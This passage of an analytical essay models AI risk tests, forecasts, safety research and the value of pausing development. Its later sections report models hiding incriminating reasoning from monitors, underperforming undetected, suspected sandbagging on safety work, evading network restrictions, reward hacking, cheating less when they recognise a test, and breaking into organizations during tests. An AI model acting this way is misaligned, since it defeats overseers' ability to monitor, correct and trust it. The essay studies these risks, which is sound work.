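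By contrast, testers can reduce under-elicitation by using more computing power, better software and additional training on the dangerous task, which bring a test score closer to a model's true ability. Tests of what a model could do are therefore more trustworthy than tests of what it would choose to do, so early warning is weaker for loss of control than for hacking.

### How well forecasts have warned

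Forecasts can give earlier warning than tests because they don't require the dangerous system to exist. They also supply the pace in the warning condition, which determines how often to test. But in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) compared recent forecasts with 18 months of actual progress and found that most had been too slow. The general public underestimated progress the most, along with superforecasters, who have the best record at predicting geopolitical events. AI experts did better, and only company leaders were somewhat too optimistic.

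Todd's forecasts were more aggressive than most, but some were still years too late. In 2025, Todd expected AI to reach 32 percent on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and 97 percent in 2030. It reached 94 percent by September 2026. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a major open mathematics problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have done so in September 2026.

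An error of this kind can remove a warning entirely. Most forecasters expected models to reach a three-hour time horizon by the end of 2026, meaning that they would succeed 80 percent of the time on software tasks that take a skilled person three hours. Models reached it in April 2026. For a forecast made in August 2025, progress expected to take 16 months took 8, which is twice the expected pace. The developer in the earlier table would have planned for a pace of 0.02 a month, which would have given a 67 percent chance of a timely warning. At the actual pace of 0.04, the developer would have had no chance of one.

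Todd identifies two mistakes behind the slow forecasts. In early 2025, it was unclear whether a recent acceleration would last, so Todd often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. Todd also misread low scores. When progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2 to 4 percent is as large a step as a rise from 10 to 20 percent, although the smaller rise looks trivial. Todd corrected both mistakes, and the forecasts improved.

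The misses don't mean that every forecast should predict faster change. They are not independent, because a single unexpected acceleration explains many of them, and forecasters were right that AI would have little effect on GDP and employment by now. This record is a reason to plan for a range of speeds and to choose a test interval that would still work if progress is near the fast end of that range. It is also a reason not to treat any single forecast as precise, for instance in a law that uses forecasts to trigger limits on development.

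### Imperfect tests and expensive ones

Defenders of today's evaluations reply that even imperfect tests narrow the range of possibilities. The hacking results support this. From The Last Ones, Zero Energy and Irregular's graded problems, evaluators know that the Astra models can break into a fairly well-protected network that nobody is watching, and that GPT-6 Astra could not yet solve the hardest problems Irregular set. Nobody could have been so specific a year earlier. In the running example, a test that misses one danger in five keeps more than three-quarters of the value of a reliable one.

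But the reply holds only for moderate losses or for developers that would otherwise press ahead. The same test became worthless to a careful developer once a catastrophe was 11 times as bad as the safe level was good. For a danger such as extinction, a warning from an imperfect test can justify stopping, but the absence of a warning can't justify going forward. GPT-6 Astra's zero on Irregular's top grade, for example, wouldn't be enough, because GPT-5.6 Sol scored zero on Zero Energy and the next generation solved it every time.

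Another objection is that testing is costly and may burden developers for little benefit. European Union law already requires the most advanced general-purpose models to be evaluated for systemic risk, and it requires regulators to act proportionately. Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026), in *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, explain what proportionality would mean for these tests. An evaluation must be suitable, meaning informative enough about the risk in question. It must also be necessary, so a regulator can't demand it if a cheaper one would be just as informative, and its burden must not clearly outweigh its benefit. They consider a saturated test a poor candidate from the start because it cannot detect further improvement.

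Mougan and colleagues suggest starting with cheap tests and moving to demanding ones only if the results are inconclusive or worrying. One of their examples, HonestCyberEval, shows the model the lines of code that contain a planted flaw. A model that fails even with this help is unlikely to find flaws in real software, but success is only weak evidence that it could. The BountyBench and CyberGym tests are more realistic but cost more to run.

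The savings depend on how many models fail the cheap test. Suppose the cheap test costs 1 unit, a demanding test costs 20, and 70 of 100 models fail the cheap one and need no further testing. Testing then costs 700 units, compared with 2,000 for giving every model only the demanding test. If all 100 models pass the cheap test, the total rises to 2,100. Screening therefore suits the many ordinary models better than the few at the frontier, where cheap tests are already saturated.

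For those few, the benefits are likely to far exceed the burden. In the running example, suppose the developer must stay at 0.2 for a full year to run a reliable test for a threshold above 0.6. The delay lowers its expected payoff by about 0.11, but the better decision adds 0.1 in every later year, which makes up for the loss in little more than a year after the delay ends. The direct costs can also be small. According to Constantin, the median successful run on Zero Energy cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, so a dozen at that price would cost about $2,000.

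Building the test was the expensive part, and applying proportionality strictly here could do harm. If evaluators wait until models have beaten every existing test before they start on a new one, the five months that Zero Energy took become part of the warning delay. Added to the six months in the earlier case, that makes eleven months. At 0.02 a month, the distance covered is then 0.22, more than twice the safety margin. Evaluators therefore have to start building a test while no model can come close to passing it, even though the spending is hardest to defend at that stage.

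## Safety research that lowers the hazard

Steering reduces the danger, while testing can only show where it lies. Better containment might raise the capability level at which systems become dangerous, by letting a developer safely run a system that would previously have escaped. A monitor that catches half of all sabotage attempts, regardless of the model's capability, reduces the hazard at every capability level without eliminating it.

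### Steering in the running example

Without safety research, the developer in the running example moves from 0.2 to 0.5 and has an expected payoff of 0.3125 per period. If research moves every possible threshold up by 0.1, the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0.3 and 1.1. The chance of surviving a move to x is then (1.1 − x)/0.8, and the best level is 0.55. If research instead halves the hazard at every level, the chance of surviving becomes the square root of its value without research.

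| Result of the research | Best level | Chance of catastrophe at the best level | Expected payoff at the best level | Chance of catastrophe at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 37.5% | 0.3125 | 37.5% |
| Every threshold moves up by 0.1 | 0.55 | 31% | 0.378 | 25% |
| The hazard halves at every level | 0.67 | 35% | 0.430 | 21% |

In both cases, the developer uses some of the extra safety to go further. At the new best level, the chance of catastrophe is almost as high as before, whereas halving the hazard would cut it to 21 percent if the developer still stopped at 0.5. When the yearly hazard in the example is 0.08x², going further cancels the whole reduction in yearly risk, because halving the hazard raises the best level from 0.5 to 0.71, where the risk is again 2 percent a year.

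These results assume that catastrophe has a payoff of zero. If it instead brings a loss of 0.6 per period, the developer should stay at 0.2 unless it has safety research. Once research has moved the threshold by 0.1, the developer should go to 0.3 and stop, which raises its payoff by half at no risk. Unlike a test, steering also helps when a rival has committed the developer to going to 0.5, because moving the threshold cuts the developer's chance of catastrophe from 37.5 to 25 percent.

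A careful developer still has to know that the research worked. If there is a 10 percent chance that it achieved nothing, moving from 0.2 to 0.3 carries a 1.25 percent chance of catastrophe. If a catastrophe would cause a loss of more than about 8 per period, or 40 times the payoff at the safe level, the developer should stay at 0.2 until it has better evidence.

### Safety knowledge as a stock

Gan models research that scales down the hazard. A single AI company, or lab, raises capability F from 0, where AI fully automates coding, to 1, where AI outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Gan calls this the takeoff period. The lab divides its computing power, or compute, among serving customers, capability research and safety research. Three equations describe what follows:

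pace = φ(F) × √(compute in capability research)

monthly growth of S = σ × y(s)

hazard = [h(F) + k(F) × pace] × e^(−S)

The pace is the speed at which capability rises. φ(F) is the productivity of capability research, which is ten times as high at the end as at the start because better models do research faster. In the last equation, h(F) is the state hazard per month and k(F) is the step hazard per unit of capability. Multiplying k(F) by the pace converts it to a monthly rate, so the two hazards can be added.

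S is the stock of safety knowledge, and adding 0.69 to it halves the hazard. Because knowledge accumulates, a month of research protects every later model as well as the current one. σ is the amount the lab adds to S in a month when it gives safety research its usual 5 percent of compute. In Gan's scenario σ is 0.086, so a month of research at that rate lowers all later hazard by 8.3 percent.

The function y(s) describes how learning speeds up with the share of compute, s, that goes to safety research. Half of the usual learning needs no dedicated compute, because the lab also learns from studying the models it has in use. The other half grows with the square root of the share:

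y(s) = 0.5 + 0.5 × √(s / 5%)

| Share of compute in safety research | Speed of learning | Months to halve the hazard |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.5 | 16.1 |
| 5% | 1 | 8.0 |
| 20% | 1.5 | 5.4 |
| 55% | 2.16 | 3.7 |
| 100% | 2.74 | 2.9 |

Devoting the first 5 percent of compute to safety research cuts the time needed to halve the hazard by eight months. Raising the share from 55 to 100 percent saves less than one month and leaves no compute for customers.

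At full speed, capability research gets 50 percent of compute, customers get 45 percent, and the takeoff period lasts 18 months. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) examines what would happen if some of the customers' compute went to safety research instead, with capability still arriving on schedule. Customers would lose 11.5 percent of the value of their services during the takeoff period, and the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent if the initial risk were lower. In both cases, the cumulative hazard falls by about half. The lab should do more of this research early, when it protects more of what follows and customers lose less by giving up compute. Taking the compute from capability research instead would slow development, which has its own costs and benefits.

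The calculation assumes that safety research doesn't advance capability. Lifland and colleagues expect most research to do some of both, and they doubt that a regulator could tell the two apart. They suggest making companies publish the code and results from their required safety compute. A company that used this compute for capability research would then pay the whole cost and share the benefit with its competitors. But it might also keep its best methods out of the published experiments, which would make the safety research less relevant to its most advanced models. Lifland and colleagues would therefore start with a minimum share of about 5 percent and raise it to perhaps 25 percent once this worked.

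### The minimum learning time

The model also gives a lower limit on how long safety research must take. In Gan's scenario, the final model would have a state hazard of 2.82 a month if nobody had learned anything about safety. Suppose the highest hazard that society allows is 0.0492 a month, or about 1.6 percent for each of three companies. The unprotected hazard is 57 times that level, so the lab needs enough knowledge to satisfy

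2.82 × e^(−S) ≤ 0.0492

This requires S to be at least 4.05, the natural logarithm of 57, which amounts to 5.8 halvings. Even with all compute in safety research, S grows by only 0.236 a month, or one halving every 2.9 months. Dividing one by the other gives the minimum:

minimum learning time = ln(unprotected hazard / allowed hazard) / fastest monthly growth of S = 4.05 / 0.236 = 17.2 months

Pausing, slowing down or reordering the research cannot shorten this time. In practice, the lab would need longer, because it also has to develop the final model and would probably want to serve some customers. If it reached the final level at full pace, the step hazard would double the total hazard and require another halving, raising the minimum to about 20 months. At the usual 5 percent share, reaching 4.05 halvings would take 47 months. A lab at full speed has 18 months, enough for 2.2 halvings.

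The lab can't leave most of this research until the danger is obvious. On the full-speed path, capability rises through the upper half of its range in the last three months, and three-quarters of the cumulative hazard falls in that period. Three months is just enough time to halve the hazard once, even if the lab stops all other work.

Knowing how well safety research works matters more than knowing the exact hazard. If the final model is twice as dangerous as the lab thought, the lab needs one more halving, which takes 2.9 months, but if safety research is half as productive as it thought, the minimum doubles to 34 months. Gan assumes that learning depends on the share of compute and not on the amount, although compute doubles every six months. In a variant where the amount matters too, the minimum is about 14 months.

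### Where the numbers come from

These figures follow from the AI Futures Project's judgments, not from data. Lifland and colleagues offered those judgments "for the sake of example" and called themselves highly uncertain. They supposed that takeoff would last 18 months and carry a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, and that a system of outside risk assessors, with a legal limit on each company's risk, could lower that chance to about 40 percent.

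Gan derives the productivity of safety research from that drop, treating the system of risk assessors as a 12-month pause at the start, with 5 percent of compute in safety research. The cumulative hazard has to fall from 1.386 to 0.511. Waiting adds 0.018, so the research must reduce the original hazard to 0.493, or 36 percent of its former size. This requires removing 8.3 percent of the remaining hazard each month for twelve months.

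The minimum learning time depends heavily on the judgments behind it. If the risk assessors could lower the chance of catastrophe only to 60 percent, the same method would give a productivity of 3.6 percent a month and a minimum of more than 31 months. If the chance at full speed were 10 percent, as in some surveys of AI researchers, with the original productivity and the same allowed hazard, the minimum would be only about six months. The disagreement about risk is therefore large enough to determine whether the minimum matters.

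### Whether early research keeps its value

In Gan's main scenario, everything a lab learns from an early model protects later models equally well. If half of that protection disappears as capability rises from 0 to 1, a lab that does all its safety research on the first model needs twice as much knowledge, and the minimum learning time rises to 34 months. Research on later models loses less of its protection because less development remains.

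Better tools are another reason to wait. Amodei argues that current models have already made safety research more productive, and Lifland and colleagues expect time near the end of the takeoff to be especially valuable because smarter AI systems could help with the research. If research becomes three times as productive over the takeoff and half of early knowledge is lost, a month of research near the end gives the final model six times as much protection as a month at the start.

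But research near the end comes too late to protect earlier models. Gan compares starting dates for a year in which the lab stops capability research and moves its compute to safety. If productivity stays constant and no knowledge is lost, the best date is the beginning, and a threefold rise in productivity doesn't change that. Losing half of early knowledge moves the best date to about month 2. There is a good reason to wait only if both happen, in which case the best date is about month 9. Even then, waiting lowers the probability of catastrophe by only 3 percentage points more than starting at once.

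How well knowledge transfers to stronger models depends on whether they fail in the same ways as weaker ones. Monitoring the reasoning that models write down, for example, became somewhat less useful within one generation. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), GPT-6 Astra can control that reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to underperform on purpose, it could do so undetected.

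Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists the more general difficulty that models' abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale. The knowledge loss Gan describes is gradual. A sudden loss would be much worse, because the lab might not discover that its methods had failed until it had trained the model they were supposed to protect.

### How misbehaviour has changed between models

Labs publish system cards, which are safety reports on new models, and many of these compare a model's misbehaviour with that of earlier ones.

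| New model | Compared with | Change in misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | About half as many flags for serious misbehaviour |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Better on most measures |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Claude Opus 4.8 | About the same |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Claude Mythos 5 | Better |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Claude Opus 5 | Slightly worse |

The Astra result comes from simulating more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal programming tasks. OpenAI attributes the better alignment to changes throughout training, from the choice of data to the grading of the model's behaviour. Anthropic's models have improved less evenly. Anthropic reports in its card for Sonnet 5 that the model is still less well aligned than the company's more capable recent models, so greater capability doesn't always mean more misbehaviour. However, Mythos 5 was only about as well aligned as Opus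 4.8, and Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was slightly less well aligned than Opus 5, although it ignored explicit constraints less often than earlier models.

A model can misbehave less often and still be more dangerous, so Astra's result does not necessarily amount to one halving of the hazard. *Section 4a*, a reader's summary of Claude Mythos Preview's system card, reports that the model cheated less than all of Anthropic's previous models on tests of reward hacking, where a model cheats to get a high score. Yet Anthropic assessed the overall risk from its misalignment as very low but higher than for earlier models. The system card describes a striking leap in its capabilities, and a more capable model can do more harm when it misbehaves.

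The number of incidents also depends on how many opportunities the model has to misbehave. According to the same summary, Mythos Preview got around network restrictions in about 0.01 percent of its training episodes. At that rate, ten million episodes would include about 1,000 such cases. If a lab halves the rate of misbehaviour and then uses the model three times as much, the number of incidents rises by 50 percent.

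### When the model recognises the test

Newer models are better at detecting when they are being tested, which makes these comparisons harder to trust. OpenAI acknowledges in Astra's system card that this awareness limits what its alignment results show. Cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, notes that Claude Mythos 5.2 scored high for such awareness in 43 percent of Anthropic's audit transcripts, compared with 32 percent for Opus 5. On Anthropic's scale, a high score means the awareness seems to affect what the model does. Cheema objects that Anthropic's system card gives little idea of how large the effect is or whether it makes the model look safer.

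A small experiment suggests that it can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, Peralice (2026) gave two models a task on which they tended to cheat. Some runs began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring the models' behaviour. Fable 5.2 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 with stronger safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

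| | Fable 5.1 cheats | Fable 5.2 cheats | Apparent improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the line | 57% | 34% | 0.7 halvings |
| With the line | 53% | 7% | 2.9 halvings |

An evaluator using only the labelled version would conclude that safety work had achieved about four times as many halvings as the unlabelled version shows. Peralice calls the work very tentative, and it covers a single task that the models could easily have recognised as artificial. But the direction of the error is worrying, because it would make safety research look most productive just as models became better at recognising tests.

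### Safety research by AI systems

AI could make safety research more productive by doing some of it, and it already does some safety work that would be too large for people. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for real break-ins during tests, which the company widened to about 481 million records after its first search missed one. An initial scan picked out 9.2 million records, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious.

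Searching records is easier to automate than inventing new safety methods, and people still have to decide whether to trust the results. Suppose checking the results takes a quarter of a research project's time, and AI does the rest ten times faster. If people check no faster than before, the whole project speeds up only about threefold.

Checking is especially important if an AI system might do safety research badly on purpose. The news outlet Transformer quotes Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, as "very worried" that Astra underperforms on safety tasks it doesn't like. This is only one researcher's suspicion, but OpenAI concedes in its system card that it would probably fail to catch a model that covertly underperformed. In Gan's scenario, if a lab believed it had the required 4.05 of safety knowledge but 30 percent of that was worthless, it would run the final model at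 3.4 times the allowed hazard.

### What a measure of hazard removed would need

Measuring the productivity of safety research would require comparing the hazard from a model with what it would have been without the research, then dividing the reduction by the amount of research. System cards instead compare one model with another. The newer model is usually more capable and has different training data and safeguards, so the comparison can't separate the effect of safety research from the other changes.

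A lab could come closer with a controlled experiment, training two copies of a model, one with a particular safety method and one without, and comparing how often they misbehave. Repeating this with the same method on a stronger model would show how well the knowledge transfers. Testers would need to make the tasks hard to distinguish from real use, or the results would have the same bias as the labelled version of Peralice's task.

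Even then, the experiment would measure common misbehaviour better than the rare kind that could lead to catastrophe. Anthropic reports that it still has difficulty reliably finding the most concerning behaviour before release. If none of 54,000 test tasks produced an attempt to escape human control, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 18,000 by a standard statistical rule, or about 55 attempts in a million tasks. A lab that knew the exact rate would still have to judge how likely each attempt was to succeed.

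## What a month of delay buys

Slowing or pausing development is one way to give safety research more time. But during a delay, existing systems remain dangerous, and people die who might have benefited from better ones. A month of delay can therefore be very valuable or do more harm than good.

### Delay without safety research

Slowing down adds state hazard and leaves step hazard unchanged, so it makes catastrophe more likely if safety research achieves nothing. Gan proves this for any rule that holds capability research to a smaller constant share of compute. In Gan's scenario, the risk of catastrophe at full speed is 75 percent. Cutting capability research's share of compute from 50 to 7.7 percent lengthens the takeoff period from 18 months to 30 and raises that risk by 5.4 percentage points. Making the lab do its research with AI models from 21 months earlier raises the risk by 16.8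 points, because most of the extra time comes near the end, when the newest models are most dangerous.

A complete pause can reduce risk even if nobody learns anything from it. Compute keeps growing during the pause, so when the lab resumes, it passes through the later, more dangerous levels faster. In Gan's scenario, a 12-month pause at the start adds 0.028 to the cumulative hazard and removes 0.201 afterwards, which lowers the probability of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points. A pause that starts after month 12.8 raises the risk instead.

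This benefit depends on each step of progress being no more dangerous when it comes quickly than when it comes slowly. If people need time to understand each new model, a burst of progress after a pause could do more harm than the pause prevented. Bostrom and the AI Futures Project both warn about this risk from an "overhang" of unused compute.

### The argument for going faster

*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) extends the point about state hazard to technology as a whole. In its basic model, the hazard rate depends only on how advanced technology is. If one level carries a hazard of 0.01 a year, getting through it in five years instead of ten cuts its contribution to the cumulative hazard from 0.1 to 0.05. Stopping for good at any level makes catastrophe certain eventually, because the hazard there stays above zero. A society that returned to the technology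 of 1924 would have a lower hazard at first, but would then have to live through the nuclear standoffs again.

Growth can also make people more willing to pay for safety, because as a society gets richer, extra consumption matters less to it and survival matters more. The hazard may therefore rise at first and then fall, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner call an "existential risk Kuznets curve". Faster growth brings the safer period forward. In the 2025 version of their paper, they conclude that the growth rate with the lowest risk is typically above zero and may be high.

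The basic argument has two limits. First, if the hazard never falls toward zero, catastrophe is certain at any speed, so going faster doesn't help. Second, the argument requires everything that affects the hazard to speed up together. In one example, protective measures improve over time regardless of technology, dividing the hazard by (1 + t)² after t years. If the hazard would otherwise grow as the square root of 1 + t, the total hazard is 2 and civilization has a 13.5 percent chance of surviving. If it would grow as (1 + t) to the power of 1.5, the total is infinite and the chance is zero.

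The second limit matters most for AI, because safety research can continue while capability research is paused. Trammell and Aschenbrenner have a good argument against halting all progress, but it gives little reason to oppose holding back one dangerous technology while people work on making it safe. The argument also doesn't apply to step hazard, which is the same at any speed.

### The value of a month

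Once safety research works, a month of delay has a benefit to set against its cost. Suppose a lab pauses briefly and then continues exactly as it would have done, only later. During the pause, it adds to its safety knowledge at a rate of m a month, which removes about that fraction of all later hazard. If A is the cumulative hazard still ahead, a month of research saves about m × A. Meanwhile the lab's current systems carry a state hazard of w a month. Gan's formula for the hazard saved is therefore

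value of a month = m × A − w

At the start of the scenario, A is 1.386 and w is 0.00235. With the usual 5 percent of compute going to safety research, m is 0.086, so a month of delay reduces cumulative hazard by 0.117, which lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 72 percent. Gan's equations give the following values for later months.

| Month | Hazard still ahead (A) | Saved by a month of research (m × A) | Cost of standing still (w) | Value of a month |
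|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.386 | 0.119 | 0.002 | 0.117 |
| 6 | 1.344 | 0.116 | 0.005 | 0.111 |
| 12 | 1.229 | 0.106 | 0.018 | 0.088 |
| 15 | 1.048 | 0.090 | 0.051 | 0.039 |
| 17 | 0.661 | 0.057 | 0.183 | −0.126 |

The value of a month of delay changes little in the first six months, then falls quickly and turns negative at month 15.9. About two-thirds of the hazard is still ahead at that point, but the lab's current system is about 35 times as dangerous to keep running as its first one.

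The value of a pause also depends on how the lab uses its compute during it. If the lab moves compute from capability research to safety research, it learns 2.16 times as fast as usual. A month's pause at the start is then worth 0.255, and pausing remains worthwhile until month 16.7. If the lab gives all its compute to customers, it learns at half the usual speed, and pausing is worthwhile only until month 14.8.

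The formula also implies that a pause breaks even when the productivity of safety research equals w divided by A. At the start, safety research has to remove only 0.17 percent of later hazard a month, about one-fiftieth of what Gan assumes. By month 15, it has to remove almost 5 percent. Someone very pessimistic about safety research could therefore still support an early pause, but would have to oppose a late one.

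Disagreement about the total risk affects how much a month of delay is worth, but not the date at which its value changes sign. Someone who thinks the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 10 percent rather than 75 should scale down A and w by the same factor. The first month of delay then still helps, but it lowers the risk by only 0.8 percentage points. Whether that justifies postponing the benefits of AI depends on costs that the formula leaves out.

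### Pausing early or late

The 12-month pause at the start, from which Gan derived the productivity of safety research, lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 40 percent. This reduction is less than twelve times what a single month achieves, because each month of research leaves less hazard for the next one to remove.

If the lab moves its capability compute to safety research during the same pause, the probability falls to 15 percent. This figure assumes that the lab then follows its original path exactly a year late. Compute quadruples in a year, so the lab needs only an eighth of its compute for capability research instead of half, and customers get the rest. In a variant where the lab pauses at month 1.5 and then puts half its compute back into capability research, the probability is 20 percent, mostly because the lab catches up and has less time to learn on the way.

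Starting the pause late leaves much more risk. By the same formula, the risk is 15 percent if the pause starts at month 0, 19 percent at month 6, 31 percent at month 12 and 50 percent at month 15. Starting it at month 17 raises the risk from 75 to 81 percent, because the lab spends a year with a very dangerous system.

Gan shows that a later pause is better only if the extra protection it gives later models outweighs two losses. Models built before the pause go without protection, and the lab has a more dangerous system during the pause.

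In the scenario, waiting to pause is worthwhile only if productivity rises threefold and half of early knowledge is lost. Together, these changes move the best date for a pause to month 9.2. By then, research is 22 percent more productive than at the start, and its findings keep 14 percent more of their value for the final models, so a month of research gives those models about 39 percent more protection. The lab loses little by waiting, because only about 6 percent of the total hazard on the full-speed path of the main scenario comes before then. A pause at month 9.2 leaves a 27 percent risk, compared with 30 percent for one at the start.

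A lab that pauses too early therefore loses little under the conditions that favour waiting, while one that pauses too late can lose far more in the main scenario. Because a lab doesn't know how close the danger is, it can't tell which month of the scenario it is in, so it should lean toward pausing early.

### Counting deaths during the delay

Gan's formula counts only the hazard from AI, whereas Bostrom also counts people who die of other causes while waiting for superintelligence. In Bostrom's simplest timing model, AI is harmless until someone launches superintelligence, which either kills everyone or cuts death rates to those of a healthy 20-year-old. Each year of safety work before the launch reduces the risk that it kills everyone by a constant percentage.

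Let P be the present risk, r the rate at which safety work reduces it, d the death rate today (1/40 a year) and d′ the death rate after a successful launch (1/1,400). Waiting a year improves the chance of surviving the launch by about r × P. But someone who would have survived the launch may die during that year, with probability d. The gain and the loss balance when

P = (d − d′) / (d + r)

If the risk is above this level, waiting increases life expectancy, and if it is below, launching does. The level doesn't depend on how high the risk was at first. A higher initial risk only means a longer wait. With an initial risk of 50 percent, the formula gives these results:

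| Yearly reduction in risk | Best delay | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 50% |
| 5% | 8.8 years | 32% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 20% | 7.3 years | 10% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3% |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1% |

The best delay is longest when safety progresses at a moderate rate. If progress is slow, people die waiting for a small improvement, and if it is fast, the risk soon falls so low that there is no reason to wait longer.

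This pattern holds only if launching is better than never launching. Without discounting, that is true for any risk below 97 percent. If people discount future years of life at 3 percent a year, the limit falls to 44 percent, so a 50 percent risk is too high to accept without safety progress. At 1 percent progress, this discounting raises the best delay from zero to 29 years. At 10 percent progress, the best delay rises only from 9.4 to 11.3 years.

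People of different ages should also want different delays. With a 50 percent initial risk, 10 percent progress and no discounting, someone who expects to live another 10 years should want a delay of about four months, while someone who expects another 60 should want almost 13 years. Bostrom argues that giving priority to the worst off, who include many of the old and sick, would favour an earlier launch.

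Even someone who cares only about people now alive may have reason to support a substantial delay. Gan's assumed productivity amounts to removing 64 percent of the hazard a year. If the risk at launch fell that fast, the optimal delay under Bostrom's formula would be 3.4 years for an initial risk of 75 percent and 1.4 years for an initial risk of 10 percent. So people who expect safety research to work well should favour a delay of at least a year across a wide range of beliefs about the risk.

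### Moving fast, then pausing before deployment

Safety research probably won't progress at a constant rate. Bostrom expects moderate progress until artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI as capable as people at most tasks) exists, because researchers can't study the system that matters before then. Once they can, he expects very rapid progress for weeks or months and fast progress for about another year. Progress should then slow as researchers run out of easier problems.

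Bostrom sums up this model's advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The best plan is often to wait a few months to a few years after building AGI before deploying it fully. It can even be worth speeding up the earlier work to reach the productive period sooner.

Safety tests make a fixed delay even less attractive. In another version, developers don't know the initial risk and test the system each time safety work has reduced the risk by a fifth. The chance of failing a test equals the current risk, so a system with an 80 percent risk fails four times in five. The tests don't distinguish moderate risks well, since a system with a 10 percent risk is only 1.125 times as likely to pass as one with a 20 percent risk. But they identify very risky systems, and the best policy is to launch sooner after repeated passes and later after repeated failures.

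Bostrom's advice conflicts with Gan's main result, that the best time to pause is at the start. The two models differ in how dangerous it is to hold an advanced system without deploying it. In Bostrom's basic model, holding the system is safe, so w is zero and a late pause is worth having as long as researchers learn anything. In Gan's, w is 0.183 a month by month 17, and research would have to be about three times as productive as usual to offset that danger. Studying the finished system could produce a large enough burst of progress, especially if the lab also moved its compute to safety research.

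Recent incidents suggest that w is not zero. Claude models broke into real organizations during tests, and OpenAI halted development after its agents had probed government sites. A late pause is therefore safest for a lab that can contain its systems and also stop using them for most of its own work. A lab that pauses but keeps running thousands of copies internally still bears much of the hazard it paused to avoid.

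Bostrom also says that near-AGI systems might make the world more dangerous in other ways, for example by making biological weapons easier to produce, which would increase the harm done by waiting. Medical progress would reduce that harm. If anti-ageing treatments arrived without superintelligence and brought d down to d′, the best choice under the simple formula would be to wait until the risk had practically disappeared.

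Bostrom warns that if a pause comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse another when they need it. A pause could also become permanent, or push development toward less careful groups. These risks weaken the case for pausing early as insurance, although a lab that pauses on its own for a few months is less likely to cause them than a government moratorium.

### The people the calculation leaves out

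Bostrom's results rest on a "person-affecting" premise: only the interests of people who already exist count. On this view, extinction is bad because it kills about eight billion people, and the loss of all later generations does not make it worse. Without superintelligence, those eight billion will die anyway, so even a very dangerous attempt to gain much longer lives can look attractive. Bostrom compares such an attempt to risky surgery for a fatal heart condition. He adopts the premise for the sake of the analysis and says that the results do not by themselves support any policy.

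Critics reply that the same arithmetic would justify killing most people to extend the lives of a few. In a footnote, Bostrom allows the risk of catastrophe to stand for the expected share of the population that dies. Suppose a treatment is certain to kill 97 percent of people and gives everyone else 1,400 years of life. The average is 42 years, more than the 40 that people can expect now, so the rule favours the treatment even though it kills 7.76 billion people so that 240 million can live much longer.

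An AI launch would expose everyone to the same risk, while the treatment sacrifices some people for others. A defender of the launch could cite this difference, but choosing the treatment's survivors by lottery would also give everyone equal odds, and most people would presumably still call it mass murder. A failed launch would leave nobody to carry on, not even the 240 million people who would survive the lottery. Anyone who rejects the lottery and cares at all about humanity's future should therefore find a 97 percent risk of extinction even harder to accept.

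The objection is stronger against the 97 percent limit than against the idea that people die because of delay. A patient can agree to dangerous surgery, but nobody has asked most of the world's population whether they accept this gamble. Bostrom does consider people who value each extra year less as life gets longer. But with the degree of caution he takes from health economics, comparing fixed lifespans of 40 and 1,400 years lowers the limit only to about 93 percent.

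Many people now alive also want humanity to continue after them. Bostrom suggests that care for relatives may roughly cancel out, since old people care about the young and young people about the old, but that argument doesn't cover this wish. Suppose the present generation would give up 10 percent of its life expectancy for the sake of future generations. If the initial risk is 50 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, the best delay then roughly doubles, from 9.4 to almost 20 years, and the risk at launch falls from 19 to 6 percent.

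### Why another model accepts almost no risk

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach a much stricter limit. They imagine a planner who chooses between two futures. Without transformative AI, consumption grows by 1.75 percent a year and humanity survives. With it, AI takes over and either kills everyone at once or raises growth to 30 percent a year. In the case they single out, with a discount rate of 3 percent, the planner accepts the gamble only if the chance of extinction is below 0.28 percent. (The paper's text misprints this as 0.0028 percent, but its table gives the right figure.)

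The size of the limit depends mainly on how much good extra consumption does. Growiec and Prettner measure this with a coefficient of risk aversion, which they set at 1.5 in this case. At that value, welfare approaches a ceiling as people get richer, so even great wealth adds little to a life that is already comfortable. If the coefficient is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare, and the limit rises to 45 percent. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones similarly finds that a one-in-three chance of extinction can be worth taking with a coefficient of 1, while a coefficient of 2 or more makes the planner very cautious.

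The 0.28 percent figure also depends on how rich people are to begin with. Growiec and Prettner measure consumption as a multiple of the minimum needed to survive, and their published limits imply a starting level of about 47,000 times that minimum, where people already have 99.5 percent of the greatest possible welfare. If people start at 100 times the minimum, which seems more plausible, the same formula gives a limit of about 6 percent. That is more than 20 times as high, but it would still rule out a gamble on the scale of Gan's scenario.

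| Calculation | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|
| Bostrom, no discounting | 97% |
| Bostrom, 3 percent discounting | 44% |
| Growiec and Prettner, risk aversion of 1 | 45% |
| Growiec and Prettner, risk aversion of 1.5, starting at 100 times the minimum | 6% |
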